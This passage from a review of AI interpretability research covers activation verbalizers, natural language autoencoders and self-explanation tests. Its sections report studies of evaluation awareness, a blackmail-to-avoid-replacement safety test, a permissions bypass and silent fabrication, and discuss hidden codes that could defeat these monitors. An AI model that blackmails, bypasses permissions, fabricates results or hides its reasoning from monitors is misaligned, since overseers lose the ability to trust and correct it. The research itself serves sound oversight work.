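They also trained a version of the oracle that received all the preceding text instead of the activations. In one early run it performed about as well as the real oracle, though they don't consider this strong evidence.

Whether a description tells more than the input also depends on the reader. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that Qwen3-8B could identify traits such as a writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the writing, but Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the writing alone. The descriptions therefore contained something that Qwen3-8B couldn't report, though a stronger reader may not have needed it.

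### Predicting the effects of prompt edits

Most tests of verbalizers concern what an activation contains. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tests whether tools that read activations help explain why a model did something. Its system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behavior in a target model's replies to real user prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause.

For example, when Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), it gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigating model, Claude Opus 4.6, renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The calculation was the same, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

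The researchers turned each edit into a claim that the edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They kept claims where the measured change was at least 50 points (true) or at most 15 (false). The false claims are not easy to spot, because each involves a cause that the investigator had thought worth testing. Other language models then removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results that didn't repeat, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

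A second model, the predictor, reads the conversation and estimates the probability that a claim is true. In the baseline it has only the conversation. In the other conditions it can also call one tool up to five times. The tool is an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder with feature descriptions, or a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA is a verbalizer trained together with another model that rebuilds the activation from the verbalizer's description. The predictor can't change the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment.

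The scores below give the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped Gemini do better than it did by reading the conversation alone, and two made it do considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the target, with more or fewer tool calls, and without the filters. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but that didn't help either.

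The tools did affect the predictions. In one case Gemma misread a piece of code, and the predictor thought the surrounding program had caused the error. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned that program and kept repeating Gemma's mistaken interpretation of the code. The predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding program, and raised the probability it gave this outcome from 0.25 to 0.72.

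In another case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc" although the user had not named a channel. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Gemma was listing famous streamers, and the predictor incorrectly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

Errors like this one canceled out the gains. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, because the descriptions made it more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect.

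The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the predictions made from the conversation improved the score by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already available from the conversation.

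CHIVE tests only causes that someone can change by editing the prompt, which favors a reader of the prompt. By contrast, the activations of a model with a trained-in secret can contain a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, and an auditor can look for whatever is out of place. Nobody knows how high a predictor could score on CHIVE, since some effects may be impossible to predict. All three predictors are also much stronger than Gemma, so the tools might still help a weaker reader, as the NLA descriptions helped Qwen3-8B.

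### What an auditor can still use

A verbalizer that conveys only the input can be useful for some purposes. Bauer and colleagues point out that even if a text-only model matched their oracles on every task, people could still use the oracles to ask whether a particular activation contains specific information. But they accept that the oracles would then be no more useful than reading the text for monitoring what a model is doing.

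Verbalizers could also save auditors time by flagging unusual descriptions across many conversations. This works better if the descriptions are accurate, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that over three quarters of the claims in descriptions from publicly released NLAs had no support in the source text.

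Another argument is that a verbalizer only has to suggest explanations, which researchers can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had done this. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The researchers gave two older Claude models a short account of each behavior and asked them to guess the cause. In every case, the right cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. There were only four cases, and the people who wrote the accounts knew the answers. But if a strong model can usually guess the cause, auditors need less help thinking of explanations than choosing between them, and CHIVE found no benefit on the second task.

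Anthropic uses verbalizers in the safety reports for its models, for example to support the statement that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues note that this statement is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions without that view, which is a claim about cause. They think auditors should treat such claims as suggestive until an experiment supports them. Most case studies in these reports also lack a comparison with someone who has read only the conversation, so readers generally can't tell how much the verbalizer added.

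## Scoring descriptions by reconstructing the activation

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, so their training covers only what someone thought to ask and could check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which trains without such answers. Its verbalizer describes an activation in words, and a partner model rebuilds the activation from that description. The verbalizer earns a reward when the reconstruction is accurate.

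### From an activation to text and back

An NLA uses three copies of one language model. The first, the target, stays unchanged. Researchers save its activation h at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through, and scale it to length 1. The second copy, the verbalizer, turns h into a description z of a few short passages. The third, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It takes z as input, and a final linear step turns its activation on the last token into an estimate of h, written ĥ.

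Untrained copies can't do this, because the verbalizer has never received such an activation as input, so it writes nonsense. Training therefore starts with supervised examples. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the guesses. At this stage the verbalizer is learning to imitate a reader's guesses, since Claude sees only the text.

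The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. A description earns a higher reward when its reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², is lower. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the writing style it learned from the examples. In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction improved.

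The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructor has an average error of 0.15, FVE is 0.7. FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial supervised training, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language announcement of the method, explains that it tests descriptions by reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. The verbalizer passes only text to the reconstructor, so the text has to contain whatever the reconstructor uses. "A poem" would give a poor reconstruction because it fits far more activations than "a couplet about to end in 'rabbit'" does. The test also scores every description without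 a human or a judge model. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or its meaning to be related to the activation.

### The developers' checks

They therefore tested the descriptions on five tasks where they knew something the activation should contain. In one, a symbol marked either the right answer or a wrong answer throughout a series of multiple-choice questions, and a grader had to tell from the descriptions which it marked. Scores rose during training for all three target models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. It scored highest of the three NLAs on four of the five tasks, despite having the lowest FVE. A model that read the full text would probably do well on all five, so these tasks are useful only for comparing NLAs.

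Two models that train together might also develop a code in which, for example, a semicolon stands for French. To look for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. If the descriptions relied on a code in their exact wording or order, these changes would destroy it and FVE would drop sharply. FVE dropped only a little, and the drop did not grow with training. However, translation preserves false statements, so this check can't detect a code in which a particular false statement stands for something else.

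False statements were common in the descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 compared individual claims with the source text, and claims about the general theme were right more often than names, quotations and other details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description cited a real chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The researchers therefore recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes. These results cover only claims about the text, because the researchers had no equivalent check for claims about the model's reasoning.

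They could, however, edit a description and see whether the model's behavior changed accordingly. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and at the end of that line the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at that one token:

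h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

Here α sets the strength. About half the time, the model's line then ended in "mouse" or "house", as intended. Other attempts gave odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Because the edited text contained "mouse", the edit may have just promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token in the formula and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they steered in a random direction. However, the model's original tendency to give even numbers depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers apparently could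 not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Testing for a belief that nobody can observe

Anthropic especially wants to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested, because a model that does may behave better than it would in real use. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced, but didn't. It never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

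Researchers can't directly check whether the model really believed this, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to make the belief stronger or weaker and checked whether the descriptions changed too. For each transcript, they took descriptions of 50 random tokens from the model's replies. They counted the transcript as "aware" if a grading model found awareness of an evaluation in any of those descriptions.

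Anthropic first compared tests with real use, and reports awareness on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding actions, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations. On seven evaluations where the rate was above 5%, the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic then steered the model toward or away from the idea of being tested, using the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched prompt that didn't. Measured awareness rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations tried. Finally, Anthropic had Claude make the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, for instance by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a request from someone in a lab. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences could be noise.

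These results support using the measure to compare conditions, but not reading 26% as the model's confidence or the true share of cases, because the rule of counting any one of 50 tokens is arbitrary. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly stated its suspicion, and even the descriptions of tokens next to those statements didn't mention the suspicion.

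Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an activation representing an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would respond to these changes in the same way as a belief. Their objection has some support, because the only two of 50 real coding transcripts that counted as aware were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure can therefore respond to testing as a topic. The objection about format applies less to steering, because the prompts stay the same. But the steering direction came from a prompt that mentions testing, so steering may add the topic without the belief. It would help to test prompts that look artificial but that the model has good reason to think are real.

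### Useful descriptions with mostly unsupported claims

Lek and colleagues tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. In one part of the evaluation, a judge model read only the description and either answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense, or picked the true continuation from ten candidates. In another, a judge checked every claim in the description against the source text.

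| Target model | Questions about the text | Picking the continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

One example shows how both results are possible. The text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and his real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description instead contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader of the description could tell that the text was about someone's real name and could probably pick the right continuation, but would not learn the name.

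The descriptions contain more than the topic, though. Lek and colleagues also used pairs of similar texts, like "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked questions on which the two differ. During training, the gap grew between how much the right text's description helped in answering these questions and how much the other text's description did. Their figures for unsupported claims may also overstate how many claims are false of the activation, because a claim about what the model expects to come next could be correct without any support in the preceding text.

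When they trained new NLAs for three models, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. FVE correlated at between 0.78 and 0.96 with an index of unsupported claims and writing defects. The two could correlate without either causing the other, because both increased during training. Anthropic's researchers had also found a roughly constant rate of false claims on Claude models. But neither study found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

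### How false descriptions can reconstruct well

The supervised start greatly affects accuracy but has very little effect on the final FVE. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) changed what Claude wrote in the examples for an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B. When every example ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 iterations. Descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping to reconstruct the activation.

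They then asked Claude to make every statement false. A judge rated only 0.7% of the resulting NLA's claims plausible, but its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA. Only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims were judged plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. These NLAs were small and trained on little data. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, 0.61, but 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were judged plausible.

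Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons why false descriptions work. The first is that a few true words may be enough. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the final word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the passage about the final word reached an FVE of 0.67. Similarly, Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, and it reached 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the activations of 12 tokens. FVE is therefore hard to interpret without such a baseline, since a score of 0 only means doing no better than guessing the average activation.

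The other possibility is that the false claims follow a pattern that the reconstructor learns. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such patterns in small models trained on template stories, where every fact was known. In all five runs, the NLA developed codes that made reconstruction depend on false wording. Dingeto detected them by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer. Changing one of these false claims made the reconstruction clearly worse in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in 8% to 23% with the independent one. True claims kept their effect with the independent reconstructor.

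Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and only about 2% of the changes clearly hurt reconstruction. This is a lower bound, because the method missed most cases in a control where the activation was known to contain the topic. Paraphrasing the descriptions had little effect, but hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction. Reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the description's general subject.

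However much FVE improves, the descriptions may still mislead a human reader. Denamganaï (2026) proves this with a relabeling argument in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "cat" and "dog" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing the activation. The reconstructions are exactly as good as before, but a person reading the descriptions will mistake cats for dogs and dogs for cats.

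Denamganaï also measured how much a reader learns from real descriptions. For about 95 conversations with each of two models, a language model wrote a true account and several false ones that differed in one or two claims. A judge then ranked the accounts. Its score is scaled so that 0% is its result with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. The judge scored 92% to 100% with the full conversation, but with the NLA's description it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. On an easier task, matching an account to the right conversation among unrelated ones, methods that used the description or the activation scored 58% to 74% for Qwen. Codes don't seem to explain Qwen's low score on the close alternatives, because a reconstructor from a different family of NLAs did no worse than the original.

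### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfectly readable description could pass the test without explaining anything. They imagine a description that first states that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then that it is where the model decides to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, someone could delete the second part, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only insofar as the edit changed the reconstruction. The score therefore doesn't depend on whether the second part is true, even though only that part describes what the activation does.

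In the steering experiments, editing a claim about the model's plan or its reward changed what the model did, which looks like a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld accept the results but reply that the new words only picked out a different activation. The model's output after steering, not the reconstruction score, showed what that activation does. This seems right. A high FVE is a reason to think that a description narrows down the activation, but finding out what the activation does still requires a separate intervention.

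The rabbit experiment is also a weak test, because steering an activation toward "mouse" might produce "mouse" even if the model had never planned to write "rabbit". A stricter test replaces the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Opus 4.6, the rhyme did not change. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier located the planning, and the rhyme consistently became "mouse". This is good evidence that the Haiku description captured the plan. The Opus description may also be correct, and the rhyme may have stayed the same because the plan matters at another layer or is spread over several tokens.

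Šekrst and Geld say the steering in the reward experiment may have worked like adding a line to the prompt about a penalty for even numbers. The activation would then affect the choice of number, but it could represent the instructions instead of a belief about them. This distinction won't matter for many audits, which only need to show that the reward formula influenced the answer, but it matters a great deal for claims about evaluation awareness, because those are specifically about what the model believes.

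### Tests closer to an auditor's questions

Bazzani and Mossing used Qwen3-8B as the target model and built tests around three things an auditor might want from an NLA. One is knowledge that the model has but can't report when asked. Besides a writer's native language, their tests of this covered a blogger's age group and the period when a book was written.

Another is whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. The hint had influenced the model if it chose the marked answer but answered correctly without the mark, and had not if it gave the same wrong answer either way. A judge had to distinguish these cases using a description of the activation at the last mark. Anthropic's similar task is only to determine whether the marks are correct, which is a fact about the text.

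The last is silent fabrication. The researchers gave the model clerical tasks that were impossible to complete because information was missing, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". Judges found this kind of evidence in only about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts. But results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare NLAs.

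Over 500 iterations of reinforcement learning, the other scores all improved in the first 100 and then diverged. Scores for reporting concepts that researchers had injected into the activations kept rising for most of training. But descriptions became worse at indicating a book's period and at naming a plausible method for a math problem that the model had solved without writing out its steps, even as reconstruction continued to improve. The researchers suggest that information more useful for rebuilding the activation took up the limited space in the description. An auditor who picks the version with the highest FVE may therefore get one that is worse for their task.

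Scores on the hint test stayed flat after the early improvement. Bazzani and Mossing think activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, which would also fit CHIVE's negative results. But in a related test on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B, Denamganaï found that the activations did contain such information and the verbalizer left it out. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of that information.

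### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each description with the source text and with four continuations written by the target model. They added its accuracy rating to the reconstruction reward for a final 50 iterations. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, though the NLA got worse at reporting injected concepts. When they used a similar reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, the description of one playlist changed from "indie, folk, psychedelic" music to "music listing involving release or artist context". The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them, so the reward doesn't directly train those claims to be accurate. Lek and colleagues also warn that supervision from the source text could make descriptions less likely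 to include information that only the activation contains.

Their own remedy, Flow-NLA, changes the reconstruction task. They begin with an example of useful information that the usual reward ignores. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be any of four directions: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). With no description, a reconstructor that guesses "right" has squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. Now suppose the description correctly says "horizontal". Only right and left remain, and guessing "right" gives errors of 0 and 4, which again average 2. Guessing "up" also gives 2. The description has ruled out half the possibilities and earned nothing, because the average of the remaining activations is still zero. In general, the lowest possible error for a guess of length 1 is

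2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description.

Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the real activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is "right" and the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up. Without a description, the best estimate is about (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. If the description is "horizontal", the reconstructor can exclude "up" and move its estimate close to (1, 0), so the verbalizer now earns a reward for the same information.

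On the three models that Lek and colleagues trained, Flow-NLA descriptions were about as useful for answering questions and had fewer writing defects. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% on Qwen, 78% to 61% on Gemma and 81% to 73% on Apertus. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and the new reward doesn't require them to be true either. The example explains why useful information can go unrewarded, but not why training with the old reward produced more false claims.

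Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead. Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The verbalizer earned more by rearranging its sentences, and the independent audit found no improvement. The alternative, called RECAP, trains the target with a combined loss:

total loss = language-modeling loss + w × error in predicting chosen facts from an activation

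Simple linear predictors are used to recover the chosen facts, such as which words appeared recently, from the activation. This pushes the target to keep those facts in an easily readable form. In the template stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, 44% of the words they stated were correct, compared with 6% without the change. For 64 chosen words, any worsening of the model's ordinary predictions was too small to distinguish from zero.

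The greater benefit is that an auditor can check the description against a separate probe. Dingeto simulated an adversary who inserted into descriptions the false words that lowered the reconstruction score least. This removed most of the score's penalty for false words, but a probe on the RECAP model still ranked true claims above false ones with a probability of 0.95. On the ordinary model, the probability was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

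This works only for facts that someone chose in advance, so it loses much of the appeal of a method that needs no questions. Adding it to a finished model also requires further training, and later fine-tuning undoes it within a few hundred steps unless the extra training continues. Even when the probe confirms a claim, the fact may not affect the model's behavior. When Dingeto patched the activations containing the chosen facts, the model's behavior barely changed.

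## Predicting a model's behavior from its own explanations

Anyone can ask a language model to explain its own answer, even without access to its activations. This explanation implies how the model will answer some other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader, even though "no" is the right answer.

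*Counterfactual simulatability* is how well readers can use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answer to a follow-up question. The follow-up question is called the *counterfactual* because it changes something about the original question. Predicting the original answer would be a poor test, since the explanation often reveals it.

### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write several follow-up questions for each explanation. Human readers predicted the model's answer only if one followed logically from the explanation, and set the question aside otherwise. For example, "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about whether pigs can use chopsticks. The researchers calculated two scores from the remaining questions:

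precision = share of predictions that match the model's real answers

generality = 1 − average similarity between two of the questions

If readers can predict answers to six of ten questions and five predictions are right, precision is 5/6, or 0.83. Generality is higher when the six questions differ more from one another, because the explanation then covers a wider range of situations.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. In one failure, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. Precision did fall for bad explanations, dropping from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model defend the answer it had not chosen. But explanations that people found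 more plausible were not more precise. The correlation was about 0.01, although different raters' plausibility scores correlated with each other at 0.39. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to write explanations people like might not make the explanations more predictive, and suggested training on simulatability instead.

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret by itself, because a reader who knows the subject and has seen the model's first answer can often guess the next one even when the explanation is useless. The reader therefore also has to make predictions without the explanation, for comparison.

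### What the explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the improvement with *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Judge models predicted GPT-5.2's answers with 72.5% accuracy when they saw only its answer to the original question, and with 82.05% accuracy when they also saw its explanation. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so NSG is 0.347. An NSG of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means they made predictions worse.

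The questions came from seven datasets. A model might read a short description of a patient and predict heart disease, or read about an employee and predict whether they will quit. The follow-up was a real record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids impossible cases. An earlier method, which edited one feature at a time, had produced some, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. In the seventh dataset, Moral Machines, the model decides whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit, and the follow-ups change the number of each kind of person.

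Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five judge models making the predictions. NSG was positive for every model, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger models in the Qwen family had more predictive explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Some prediction errors were unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Even so, always predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have given an NSG of 78%, compared with the measured 36%.

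NSG varied widely across datasets and models. It was 43% on diabetes questions but 6% on Moral Machines, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse (−30%). In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was better not to take active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve. All five judges predicted incorrectly after reading the explanation in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but the count may include cases where all the judges would have been wrong without the explanation too.

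The size of the gain also depends on the judge. The two strongest judges gained about 5 points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. Without explanations, the judges predicted too many changes in the model's answer, though the two strongest made this mistake less often. When the model had kept its answer, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% of the time with it. An explanation could have this effect just by making the first answer look well supported. A useful comparison would be a rule that always predicts the same answer as before.

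### Explanations written by other models

Perhaps any sensible explanation would help as much as the model's own. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations were consistently better:

| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
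| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

One example shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2 emphasized that she had been at the company less than two years, while Sonnet emphasized that her salary and job level were low for her age and degree. The follow-up gave her more education and more time at the company. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet didn't, as their explanations would suggest. All five judges predicted correctly from the model's own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

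Mayne and colleagues take the advantage of a model's own explanations over other models' explanations as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Models that reason before answering might just be summarizing that reasoning, but the advantage also appeared for Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering. However, other models' explanations provided about 90% of the gain, so most of what helped the judges was not specific to the model being explained.

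The comparison is also an easier test for the self-explanations than it may seem, because the other models were explaining their own answers and had no chance to study the model whose behavior the judges were predicting. An outsider that had read a few hundred of GPT-5.2's answers might have noticed how much weight GPT-5.2 gives to time at the company. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter standard from Song and colleagues, under which a model must beat any outside method that uses no more computation than the model does. The same paper notes that a model can predict its own answers by working out what it would answer, without knowing anything about how it reaches them.

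*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model trained to explain its own behavior explained that behavior more accurately than a second trained model did. This makes it less likely that outsiders do worse only because they lack practice, though the comparison is with one particular outsider.

### People and judge models

The predictors in these experiments were language models, but explanations are often for people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and language models as predictors on StrategyQA, using seven sets of follow-up questions. Three language models wrote one set each. The other four sets each used one kind of edit to the original questions: changing a premise (such as asking whether a French president, rather than the king of France, visited Berlin), adding facts, replacing a key word with a related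 one, or replacing words like "all" with words like "some".

Twenty-eight volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models, predicted GPT-4's answers before and after seeing its explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct answers out of 700 that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may come from seeing the questions a second time, but it is far out of proportion to the improvement in accuracy. One volunteer's notes show how an explanation can mislead. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so the volunteer wrongly predicted that it would call police work dangerous.

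The judge models seemed to benefit much more. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. The table compares people with the stronger judge when both predicted GPT-4's answers. Each cell gives accuracy without explanations, then with them. The judge's figures are averages of the results for reasoning written before the answer and explanations written after it.

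| Follow-up questions | People | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56%, 54% | 49%, 69% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46%, 47% | 64%, 81% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58%, 58% | 60%, 78% |
| Changed premise | 36%, 40% | 54%, 76% |
| Added facts | 76%, 82% | 81%, 83% |
| Replaced key word | 76%, 80% | 33%, 53% |
| Changed "all", "some", etc. | 82%, 84% | 44%, 66% |

Much of the difference comes from the scoring. People had to guess every time, but a judge could decline to answer, and Hong and Roth counted that as wrong. For example, when GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to questions written by GPT-4, reading GPT-4's chains of thought raised its accuracy from 66% to 81%. But it also answered more questions, 92% instead of 77%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 86% to 88%. If it had guessed at random on the rest, its overall accuracy would have risen from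 about 78% to 85%, half the reported gain. The explanations mainly made the judge answer more often, much as they made people more confident.

The weaker judge gave the same yes-or-no answer as people on only about 60% of questions, so how much an explanation helps a judge is not a reliable estimate of how much it will help a person.

### Training on the measure

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that makes their behavior easier to predict, roughly as Chen and colleagues had suggested. In their main setting, they added a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion on the answer. A judge read the model's reasoning and answer, then predicted how the model would answer the same question without the cue. The next section covers tests with hints, which use similar cues.

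If the judge is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue influenced it, until the judge gets the prediction right or ten attempts have failed. The model then learns to make the helpful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely. Leaving out a small constant, the loss is

loss = −R log p(helpful) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(misleading))

where p is the probability the model gives to a piece of reasoning and its answer. R is a weight, which is 5 when the reasoning changes whether the judge's prediction is right.

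Before this training, the judge detected 12% of the cases in which a cue changed gpt-oss-120b's answer on SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Afterward, it detected 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's donut and added that she thought it wasn't. The trained model wrote in its reasoning that most people would call it wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered "no". The untrained model also mentioned the user's opinion and answered "no", but it did not write that the opinion had influenced its answer.

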